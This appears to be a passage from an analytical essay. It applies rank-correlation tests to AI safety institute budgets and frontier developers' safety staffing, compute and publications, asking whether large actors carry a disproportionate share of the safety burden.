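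Some sources give larger figures for the UK and the US. Japan's Cabinet Office lists £100 million for the UK institute, but that was its initial budget and would overstate its current annual funding by two thirds. NIST has requested $28.0 million for its centre in fiscal year 2027, but Congress had not approved the request by June 2026.

It is unclear whether some of Canada's funding is new. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, reports that a national strategy published in June includes C$50 million for the country's AI safety institute. This may be an addition to the original C$50 million or the same money announced again. The table includes only one sum of C$50 million, which gives C$10 million a year.

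Japan's funding is the hardest to convert to a yearly figure. Its institute got ¥380 million in an earlier supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion in the latest, 23 times as much. The new money pays for things a country doesn't buy every year, such as the test bed. Regular funding looks far smaller. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of AI spending for fiscal year 2026, lists only ¥1.1 billion for all AI governance, and about ¥0.8 billion of that is for research at the education ministry. The plan for the institute lists stable funding as something the government still has to work out. Counting the ¥8.8 billion as one year's budget therefore puts Japan's contribution near the top of its plausible range.

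### Market exchange rates and purchasing-power parity

Comparing countries' GDP requires converting it into a common currency. Market exchange rates are the rates at which banks trade currencies. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) instead adjusts for local prices, so that the same amount buys roughly the same goods everywhere. Haircuts and rent are cheaper in Japan than in the US, so Japan's GDP is higher at PPP (about $6.8 trillion) than at market rates (about $4.3 trillion).

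Using market exchange rates or PPP makes no difference to a country's burden, as long as the analyst converts the budget and GDP in the same way. At 150 yen to the dollar, Japan's ¥8.8 billion budget is $59 million, or about $14 per $1 million of GDP. At PPP the budget becomes $93 million, but GDP rises by the same proportion, so the burden is still $14. An analyst who divided the $59 million by GDP at PPP would get less than $9 and understate Japan's burden by about a third.

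The order of countries by size can depend on whether GDP is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP) or at market exchange rates. Japan's economy is about 50% larger than the UK's at PPP. At market rates it is less than 10% larger, so a modest fall in the yen would put the UK ahead. China's economy is larger than the US economy at PPP but smaller at market rates.

Market exchange rates suit these budgets better than purchasing power parity (PPP). To hire a researcher away from OpenAI, an institute has to offer pay that is competitive in San Francisco, and it buys chips at world prices. Cheap rent in Tokyo lowers the cost of an office and of staff who would never leave Japan, but neither is scarce. The case for PPP is stronger if size stands for what a country's people have to lose, because PPP tracks their standard of living more closely.

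### National compute

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, counts 5,427 data centres in the US, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This count gives a small server room the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips. The chapter also estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, but breaks this down by chip manufacturer, not by country.

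A national compute total would also depend on which chips count as the country's own. An American company's data centre in Canada is Canadian compute if size is meant to measure what the government could tax or regulate, and American compute if it is meant to measure what a country's developers can use.

The US clearly ranks first on compute. These figures don't establish the order of the UK, Japan and Canada, but the US's first place is enough to determine the sign of the coefficient.

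### Counting notable models

For capability, the AI Index counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for being state of the art, historically significant or highly cited. Two versions of the 2026 chapter are in circulation:

| Models from 2025 | Epoch AI data of 12 February 2026 | Epoch AI data of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Singapore | Not shown | 1 |
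| UK, France, Canada, Hong Kong | 1 each | 1 each |
| All models in the dataset | 95 | 102 |

The April version is current, and the summary on Stanford HAI's website uses its figures. Both versions follow the same counting rule, but they differ because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones.

New models probably don't explain the whole change. The dataset grew by seven models, but the countries' counts grew by 18 in total. A model counts for every country where one of its authors has an institutional affiliation, so a joint project can add to several countries' counts. The seven new models would have to average more than two countries each to account for all 18. More likely, some older entries also gained a country label.

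The UK's count of one notable model depends on how the dataset labels DeepMind. In its tally by organisation, Stanford HAI credits Google with 14 notable models in 2025 and counts DeepMind's work as Google's. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the UK's count could have been several times higher if the dataset had recorded DeepMind as a UK organisation.

Even the order of the top two countries depends on which models are counted. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, also uses Epoch AI data but counts 164 "frontier" models for 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68. A country whose companies release many similar models will do better in a broad count than in a selective one, and neither count measures how capable the best model is.

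Model counts are nearly useless as a divisor for the four countries in the test. The UK and Canada have one model each, and Japan does not appear in the chart, which covers only selected places. Japan's count might be zero, and dividing by zero would make its burden infinite.

Private investment in AI companies is a more practical measure of a country's AI industry, because figures are available for all four countries. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a presentation from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives the totals for 2024. Private investment is money flowing into companies, so it reflects expectations more than existing models.

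### The rank test on four countries

The budgets below are converted to US dollars at 150 yen and 75 pence to the dollar, the rates implied by the Cabinet Office's conversions, and at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. GDP figures are for 2025 and are rounded.

| | Annual budget, $ million | GDP at market rates, $ trillion | GDP at PPP, $ trillion | Budget per $1 million of GDP | Private AI investment, $ billion | Budget per $1 billion of AI investment |
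|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 11 | 30.6 | 30.6 | $0.36 | 109.1 | $0.1 million |
| Japan | 59 | 4.3 | 6.8 | $14 | 0.9 | $63 million |
| UK | 80 | 4.0 | 4.5 | $20 | 4.5 | $18 million |
| Canada | 7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | $3.1 | 2.9 | $2.5 million |

The US has by far the largest economy and devotes by far the smallest share of its GDP to its institute. The UK's share is about 55 times as large. Staff numbers show the same pattern. Japan's Cabinet Office reports more than 200 people at the UK institute, 31 at Japan's (some of them part-time) and about 30 at the American centre, although the American figure is from 2024.

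Here are the Spearman coefficients, with exact one-sided p-values in brackets.

| Size measure | All four | Without the US | Without the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates | −0.4 (79%) | 0.5 (50%) | −0.5 (83%) |
| GDP at PPP | −0.4 (79%) | 0.5 (50%) | −0.5 (83%) |
| Private AI investment | −0.8 (96%) | −0.5 (83%) | −1 (100%) |
| Compute, any order below the US | −1 to −0.2 (63–100%) | −1 to 1 (17–100%) | −1 to −0.5 (83–100%) |
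| Notable models, depending on Japan's count | −0.95 to −0.63 (83–100%) | −0.87 to 0 (67–100%) | −1 to −0.5 (83–100%) |

With all four countries, every coefficient is negative. This follows from the position of the US alone. If the largest of *n* actors has the lowest burden, each of the others ranks at least one place higher on burden, on average, than on size, and the highest possible coefficient is

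1 − 6/(n + 1)

For four countries that is −0.2, whatever the order of the other three. The US keeps the lowest burden by compute because the UK and Japan spend more than it does and have far fewer chips, and Canada would need about two thirds as much compute as the US for its burden to fall below the US level.

These results do not support the exploitation hypothesis, but they are not evidence that small countries carry a larger burden. If size and burden were unrelated, a coefficient of −0.4 or lower would occur 38% of the time. Given the spreads in these data, budgets unrelated to GDP would produce a correlation of −0.69 between log burden and log GDP, close to the actual −0.77. The four budgets look much as they would if governments had set them without regard to the size of their economies.

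Without the US, the sign of the coefficient by GDP depends on how Japan's budget is counted. If the annual budget is the earlier ¥380 million instead of ¥8.8 billion, Japan falls behind Canada, and the coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The same happens if the ¥8.8 billion is spread over more than about four years. With all four countries, the smaller Japanese figure lowers the coefficient from −0.4 to −0.8, while a yen weak enough to put the UK's economy ahead of Japan's would raise it from −0.4 to −0.2.

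### The missing institutes

The table gives the annual budget at which each missing actor would match the burden of the US or the UK. It includes China and India, which are not on the Japanese institute's list.

| | GDP at market rates, $ trillion | Budget to match the US, $ million | Budget to match the UK, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 21 | 8 | 420 |
| China | 19.4 | 7 | 390 |
| India | 4.1 | 1.5 | 82 |
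| France | 3.4 | 1.2 | 68 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 0.7 | 38 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Singapore | 0.57 | 0.2 | 11 |

Any of the smaller economies would carry a larger burden than the US, relative to its size, by funding an institute with a handful of researchers. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024) reported that the EU and Singapore had each announced more funding than the American maximum of $10 million. Even if Singapore's money had to last ten years, its burden would be several times that of the US. It is less certain that the EU's burden is larger, because the EU would need to spend about $8 million every year to match the US burden.

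If the US still has the lowest burden in a group of ten, the coefficient can be at most 0.45, below the 0.564 needed for significance. Finding the other countries' missing budgets could therefore make the coefficient positive, but it could not significantly support the exploitation hypothesis unless some of those countries contribute even less than the US for their size.

### The EU and its members

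The EU and France both belong to the international network. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, functions as a safety institute, and France has had its own body, INESIA, since February 2025. Including both in the test counts the French economy twice and treats French payments into the EU budget as the EU's contribution rather than France's.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI Office spends $40 million a year on safety, INESIA spends $5 million, and France funds 16% of the EU budget. Counting only INESIA, France spends $1.5 per $1 million of GDP. Adding its $6.4 million share of the AI Office's spending raises this to $3.4, which moves France from below Canada to above it.

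An analyst can treat the EU as one actor and add its members' institutes to the AI Office, or treat the members as separate actors and divide the AI Office's budget among them. The second option gives more observations, but most of the added countries would have no institute of their own. Their burdens would be nearly identical relative to national income, because they would all pay for the same office roughly in proportion to that income. Their contributions would resemble NATO members' payments for jointly funded pipelines more than their spending on their own armies.

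The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI Act, so its whole budget would be too broad a measure. That budget includes regulatory costs, such as the salaries of officials who check paperwork. But tests by an enforcer count just as much as tests by an institute without legal powers.

### China

China's AI safety work is spread across universities, state-backed laboratories and government research bodies, and the country has no single institute with a budget comparable to the UK's. Leaving China out removes the second-largest economy from the test, and entering its budget as zero would be wrong.

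At market exchange rates, adding China would give a coefficient between −0.7 and −0.1, depending on where its burden ranks among the other four. The coefficient would be negative even if China spent more for its size than the UK, which would take about $390 million a year. At PPP, China becomes the largest economy and the range is wider. The coefficient would be 0.3 if China's burden were above the UK's, and zero if it were between Japan's and the UK's.

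### Countries without an institute

A sample of countries with institutes leaves out the countries most likely to be free-riding. Most of the missing countries are small, because an institute needs a minimum number of staff whatever the size of the economy. A country the size of Kenya would have to spend a much larger share of its income than Japan to employ a team of 30. The small countries in the sample are those that chose to pay anyway, which biases the coefficient on size downwards.

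The bias can be large. Kenya belongs to the network, but the Japan AI Safety Institute lists no institute there. Adding Kenya to the original four countries with a budget of zero raises the coefficient by GDP from −0.4 to 0.3. Adding five such countries, all smaller than Canada, would raise it to 0.79, with an exact p-value of 1.1%. The four original budgets are the same in each case, and the US still has the lowest burden of the countries that pay anything.

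That significant result would mostly show that very small countries lack safety institutes. Whether it supports the exploitation hypothesis depends on why they lack them. They may be relying on British and American tests, or they may have other priorities and no AI developers to test. Large countries without an institute move the coefficient in the opposite direction.

The choice of countries can decide the result, so researchers should set the rule for including them before looking at budgets. Network membership is convenient to use but tends to exclude countries that contribute nothing, because joining is itself a small contribution to safety. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the network's ten initial members and mentions Germany and Italy as potential ones. A GDP cutoff, such as the 20 largest economies, would include large countries whether or not they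 take part, and would leave out the dozens of tiny economies that could not reasonably run an institute.

### Safety money outside the institutes

An institute's budget can be a small part of what a government spends on AI safety. In the US, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's AI research and measurement work at $55 million, including the $10 million for the centre. Counting all of it as safety spending raises the American burden to $1.8 per $1 million of GDP, still the lowest of the four countries. But defence agencies and university grants also fund research on making AI systems reliable. If American spending exceeded about $95 million, the US burden would be higher than Canada's and the coefficient would rise from −0.4 to 0.2. To match the UK's burden, the US would have to spend about $610 million.

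A list of AI spending from Japan's Cabinet Office includes ¥24 billion for AI governance. This covers strengthening the country's AI safety institute, research on model transparency, technology to counter online misinformation, and help for South-East Asian countries with their AI rules. The total is $37 per $1 million of GDP, almost twice the UK's burden. But comparing it with the UK institute's budget alone would be misleading, because British universities and defence laboratories also do related work.

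The institutes also pass some of their money to outside researchers. Part of the Canadian institute's budget goes to investigator-led projects through the research organisation CIFAR, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The UK institute launched a £5 million grant programme in 2025, according to the UK government. If a university reports a grant like this as its own safety spending, a national total would count the money twice.

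A broader total would measure a country's effort better, but only if it used the same definition in every country. Until then, institute budgets at least allow a comparison between similar bodies.

But the institutes' work is not equally useful to other countries. ABC News reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research. A government that reads the results in private gets most of the benefit itself, so the centre's $11 million may contribute less to the public good than the same amount would elsewhere. The requested increase to $28.0 million is also partly for national advantage. Gates and Szakal list the global adoption of American AI and the analysis of Chinese models among its purposes. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a great power may supply a global public good while pursuing its own interests, for instance by setting standards that others adopt. The request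 also covers tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, which could protect everyone if the developer fixes what the centre finds.

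## Running the test when the figures are secret

Most size and staff figures for AI developers are rough estimates, but the calculations so far treat each one as exact. An analyst can instead give each figure a range and calculate worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest coefficients possible with values in those ranges. If some values are more likely than others, the analyst can draw values at random according to their likelihood and count how often the coefficient is positive or negative.

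### Which compute orders are possible

If the 90% ranges that Epoch AI gives for two developers' compute don't overlap, we can be fairly confident which developer has more. Only three of the ten pairs have ranges that don't overlap. SpaceXAI is in all three, because its entire range is below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

For the other seven pairs, the table shows how likely the developer with the higher median is to have more compute. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of each developer's compute follows a bell curve with Epoch AI's median and width, and that errors in the five estimates are unrelated.

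| Pair | Chance that the first has more compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta | 95% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | 92% |
| Meta, SpaceXAI | 92% |
| DeepMind, Meta | 87% |
| DeepMind, Anthropic | 79% |
| Anthropic, Meta | 68% |
| OpenAI, DeepMind | 62% |

Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders, and the ranges allow 30 of them. SpaceXAI must be fourth or fifth. If it is fifth, the other four can come in any of 24 orders, because their ranges all include the values from 1.25 to 1.64 million H100-equivalents. If it is fourth, Meta is fifth and the top three can come in any of six orders.

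Outside knowledge can rule out more orders. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI almost certainly had significantly more compute than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. If we accept this, 15 orders remain.

### Worst-case bounds

Safety staff are the harder figure. OpenAI has about 200 and SpaceXAI two or three, and subtraction leaves about 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together. Suppose each of those two has at least 40, and let every developer's compute take any value in its range. These two sets of permitted values give the extremes:

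| | Compute, millions | Safety staff | Staff per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest coefficient: 0.2** | | | |
| DeepMind | 2.55 | 85 | 33 |
| OpenAI | 2.19 | 200 | 91 |
| Anthropic | 0.84 | 85 | 101 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 2.5 | 4 |
| **Highest coefficient: 1** | | | |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 200 | 115 |
| DeepMind | 1.58 | 110 | 70 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 60 | 50 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 2.5 | 4 |

The coefficient is positive for every permitted combination, but only because SpaceXAI always has the least compute and the lowest burden of the four. The US guaranteed a negative result among the safety institutes in the same way. Without SpaceXAI, the bounds are −1 and 1, so the sign could be either positive or negative.

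The sign of the coefficient also depends on leaving out Meta, which has not said how many safety staff it has. If Meta had 70 and the least compute in its range, and the other four developers had the figures in the first half of the table, Meta would be the smallest of the five and have the highest burden. The coefficient would then be −0.4.

Publication counts are public, so only the compute figures vary. In 2025 Anthropic had 20 publications, OpenAI and DeepMind had nine each, Meta had one and SpaceXAI had none. Whatever the true compute figures are, Anthropic has the highest burden, and Meta and SpaceXAI have the two lowest. The coefficient can be anything from 0 to 0.9. It reaches 0.9, the lowest significant value for five actors, only if Anthropic had more compute than both OpenAI and DeepMind. If OpenAI had more than Anthropic, the maximum is 0.7. Epoch AI considers it almost certain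 that Anthropic did not have more compute than both, so the publication data can't give a significant result in favour of the exploitation hypothesis unless Epoch AI is wrong.

Worst-case bounds assume only that every true value lies within its range, but even that is a fairly strong assumption. If five ranges each have a 90% chance of containing the true value and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five do is 59%. Wider ranges would be safer but would usually give less informative bounds. The method also gives equal weight to a barely possible combination of values and the most likely one.

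### Random draws

To find out how often the coefficient takes each sign, an analyst draws a value for every uncertain figure, calculates the coefficient and repeats this thousands of times. As before, the same draw of a developer's compute has to be used in both the size ranking and the division.

The staff test uses the same bell curves for compute. Anthropic's safety staff can be any number from 40 to 130 with equal probability, and DeepMind has the rest of the 170. The coefficient for the four developers is positive in more than 99% of draws and equals 1, the only significant value, in about a fifth of them. Without SpaceXAI, it is positive in about 57% of draws and negative in 43%, so the data give little evidence for either sign among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

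These percentages require more assumptions than the bounds do. They assume that every split of the 170 people is equally likely, which nobody has evidence for. The coefficient for the three developers is positive in about 82% of draws if Anthropic has 40 of those people, and in about 34% if it has 130. The percentages also assume that the compute errors are unrelated. This gives Anthropic more compute than OpenAI in 8% of draws, and discarding those draws raises the share with a positive coefficient from 57% to just over 60%.

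The 57% therefore reflects the analyst's assumptions about the figures, not the probability that large developers are being exploited. The draws are most useful for finding out which missing figure matters most, and here that is clearly the number of safety staff at Anthropic.

### Specification curves

Specification-curve analysis varies the contribution and size measures, which both earlier methods keep fixed. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes three steps. The researcher first lists every specification (combination of analytical choices) that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then runs them all and plots the results, and then tests them jointly.

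The plot usually orders the results from lowest to highest and marks, below each one, the choices that produced it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) does this for ten papers, marking the three choices that most often overturned each paper's result. A reader can see, for example, whether all the negative results come from one way of measuring size.

Here is the full grid for the AI developers. The first number in each filled cell is the Spearman coefficient for all developers with figures, and the second is the same coefficient without SpaceXAI. The other cells list the reason there is no coefficient.

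| Contribution | Compute | Total employees | Revenue, 2025 | Valuation | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.4 / −0.5 | −0.8 / −1 | Dates differ | Can't divide by score |
| Safety publications, 2025 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.2 / −1 | −0.6 / −0.8 | Dates differ | Can't divide by score |
| Compute used for safety | Anthropic only | Anthropic only | Anthropic only | Anthropic only | Anthropic only |
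| Outside testers' time | No comparable totals | No comparable totals | No comparable totals | No comparable totals | No comparable totals |

Only six of the 20 cells can be filled, and some of those rest on assumptions. The safety staff row uses the even split between Anthropic and DeepMind. The employee column uses assumed headcounts for DeepMind and SpaceXAI and leaves out Meta's lab.

Four of the six coefficients are positive when SpaceXAI is included, and four are negative when it isn't. The size measure matters too, since both revenue coefficients are negative with or without SpaceXAI. Using publications instead of staff never changes the sign in this table.

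Researchers disagree about how to read such a collection of results. *IPMAN* (2026) contrasts joint testing with an older method, extreme bounds analysis, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates. For the developers, these are −0.8 and 0.8. The paper also reports that scholars tend to prefer asking which choices change the result over interpreting the spread of the estimates. That preference seems right for a table this small, because much of the spread comes from one decision, dividing by revenue, while the spread alone could suggest that the data are pure noise.

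The analyst also has to decide which cells to include in the table. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues for including only specifications based on a causal account that someone is prepared to defend. When it applied this rule to three well-known analyses, one apparently fragile result remained fragile, another proved to be unstable because of specifications the rule excludes, and the rule reversed the verdict on the third.

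By that standard, the revenue column is doubtful, because it compares two labs' safety work with their parent companies' revenue. Removing it would leave four coefficients, all positive. The argument for removing it is good, but it is less convincing when an analyst makes it only after seeing the negative coefficients.

### Six cells and four companies

Four of the six coefficients are positive, but the six mostly reuse the same four companies, so they are not independent evidence. SpaceXAI does almost no safety work, which raises all four coefficients that measure size by compute or employees. Anthropic's small revenue lowers both coefficients that measure size by revenue. If the report of two or three safety staff at SpaceXAI is wrong, all three cells in the top row may be wrong too.

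The number of cells is also easy to inflate. Using each of the four possible figures for Anthropic's revenue would turn one revenue column into four. Splitting compute into research, inference and final training runs would add columns on the other side. Neither change would add a company, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues ask for specifications that are not redundant.

The third step, the joint test, deals with this properly. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis* explains that it tests whether the results as a whole are inconsistent with no effect. For the developers, one would keep each company's burden figures together, shuffle which company's size figures they are paired with, and recalculate every cell. With four companies there are only 24 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 24, however many cells the table has.

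The developers' results are far from that. We have to drop Meta to give every cell the same four companies, and this lowers the publication coefficients to 0.2 by compute and −0.8 by revenue. The six coefficients then average exactly zero, which is also their average across all 24 shuffles.

### Choosing the denominator after seeing the results

Depending on the result they wanted, an analyst could divide safety staff by compute and report a coefficient of 0.8, to show that large developers carry more, or divide the same staff by revenue and report −0.8, to show the opposite. They could defend either choice, and a reader who saw only one result would not know that the other existed.

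This doesn't require dishonesty. Simonsohn and colleagues describe analytical decisions as "defensible, arbitrary and motivated", and think these decisions probably bias results towards the story the researchers want to tell. People can also find a respectable reason for almost any choice. The same three researchers (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) open a retrospective on their earlier paper about false positives by quoting an article that had cited it as a reason to avoid a larger sample, even though larger samples do not make false positives more likely.

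Trying several denominators also makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. With five developers and no real relationship, a one-sided test has a 4.2% chance of producing a significant coefficient. An analyst who tries three unrelated size measures and reports the best result has a 12% chance. Real size measures are related, so the increase would be smaller. However, an analyst willing to report a significant result in either direction doubles the 4.2% chance even with a single measure.

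The remedy is to publish the choices before seeing the figures. For the developers, a plan could specify:

- safety staff, under a stated definition, divided by total compute, both on 31 December 2026
- the five developers as the sample, with worst-case bounds if one of them gives no figure
- a one-sided Spearman test, because the exploitation hypothesis predicts a positive sign
- revenue as a secondary size measure, to be reported whatever it shows

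A plan like this does little for the 2025 figures, because anyone writing it now can already see them. It works for figures that nobody outside the companies has seen yet. Choosing compute in advance also doesn't make it the right measure of size. If the theory requires a measure of how much a company values safety, a test using compute will be honest but will answer a slightly different question.

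### What the companies disclose

| Figure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Accounts of the listed companies; less regular figures for OpenAI |
| Total compute | OpenAI's power capacity for 2023–2025; SpaceX's for March 2026; estimates for the rest |
| Safety staff | About 200 at OpenAI, from court testimony; press reports for SpaceXAI |
| Compute used for safety | Anthropic's estimate for one week |
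| Outside testers' time | Terms of some agreements |

Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, so this secrecy widens the range of size estimates but doesn't prevent the test.

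*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies, which averaged about 40 points out of 100. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta fell from 60 to 31, partly because it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that OpenAI lost 14 points. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fourth to second.

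These scores cover many subjects besides safety, but the changes in them show that companies choose what to reveal, which is a problem for the burden test. A company with few safety staff has a reason not to disclose the number, so replacing Meta's missing figure with the average for the other companies would probably overstate its contribution. Worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they don't depend on why a figure is missing.

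Stock market listings have helped measure companies' size more than their contributions to safety. SpaceX's prospectus helped Epoch AI estimate the company's rented computing, but it combines cloud computing with other infrastructure and does not give the 2024 total for the two. Anthropic's prospectus does not list safety separately among its uses of compute.

Other companies' accounts sometimes also help. Nvidia reported that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud services, and Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI. But even official statements can be ambiguous. When Alphabet said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, it did not make clear whether it meant electricity, money or processing capacity.

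California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law uses revenue and training compute to decide which companies it covers, but it doesn't require them to publish their total compute, safety budget or number of safety staff. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training and give that documentation to regulators on request, but not to publish it.

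The laws seem to have led companies to produce more documents. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A framework describes what a company intends to do at certain levels of risk, so it can't be used in a burden calculation unless the company also reports the people, money or compute devoted to it.

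**The White House deadlines.** In December 2026, six companies agreed on dates for commitments they had made in a September accord with the US government. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so the group includes all five frontier developers or their parents. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the terms:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
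|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the five sets a minimum size for the safety team or commits a company to publishing its headcount, budget or compute. A team of two would meet the first commitment as worded, so a company with two or three safety staff might not have to hire anyone.

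The auditors could still make the test much better. An auditor with access to staff lists and computing records could confirm a company's safety headcount and total compute without revealing what anyone was working on. If all five developers published those two numbers under shared definitions, the staff test could include Meta and would no longer need the assumed split between Anthropic and DeepMind, though five companies would still be a very small sample.
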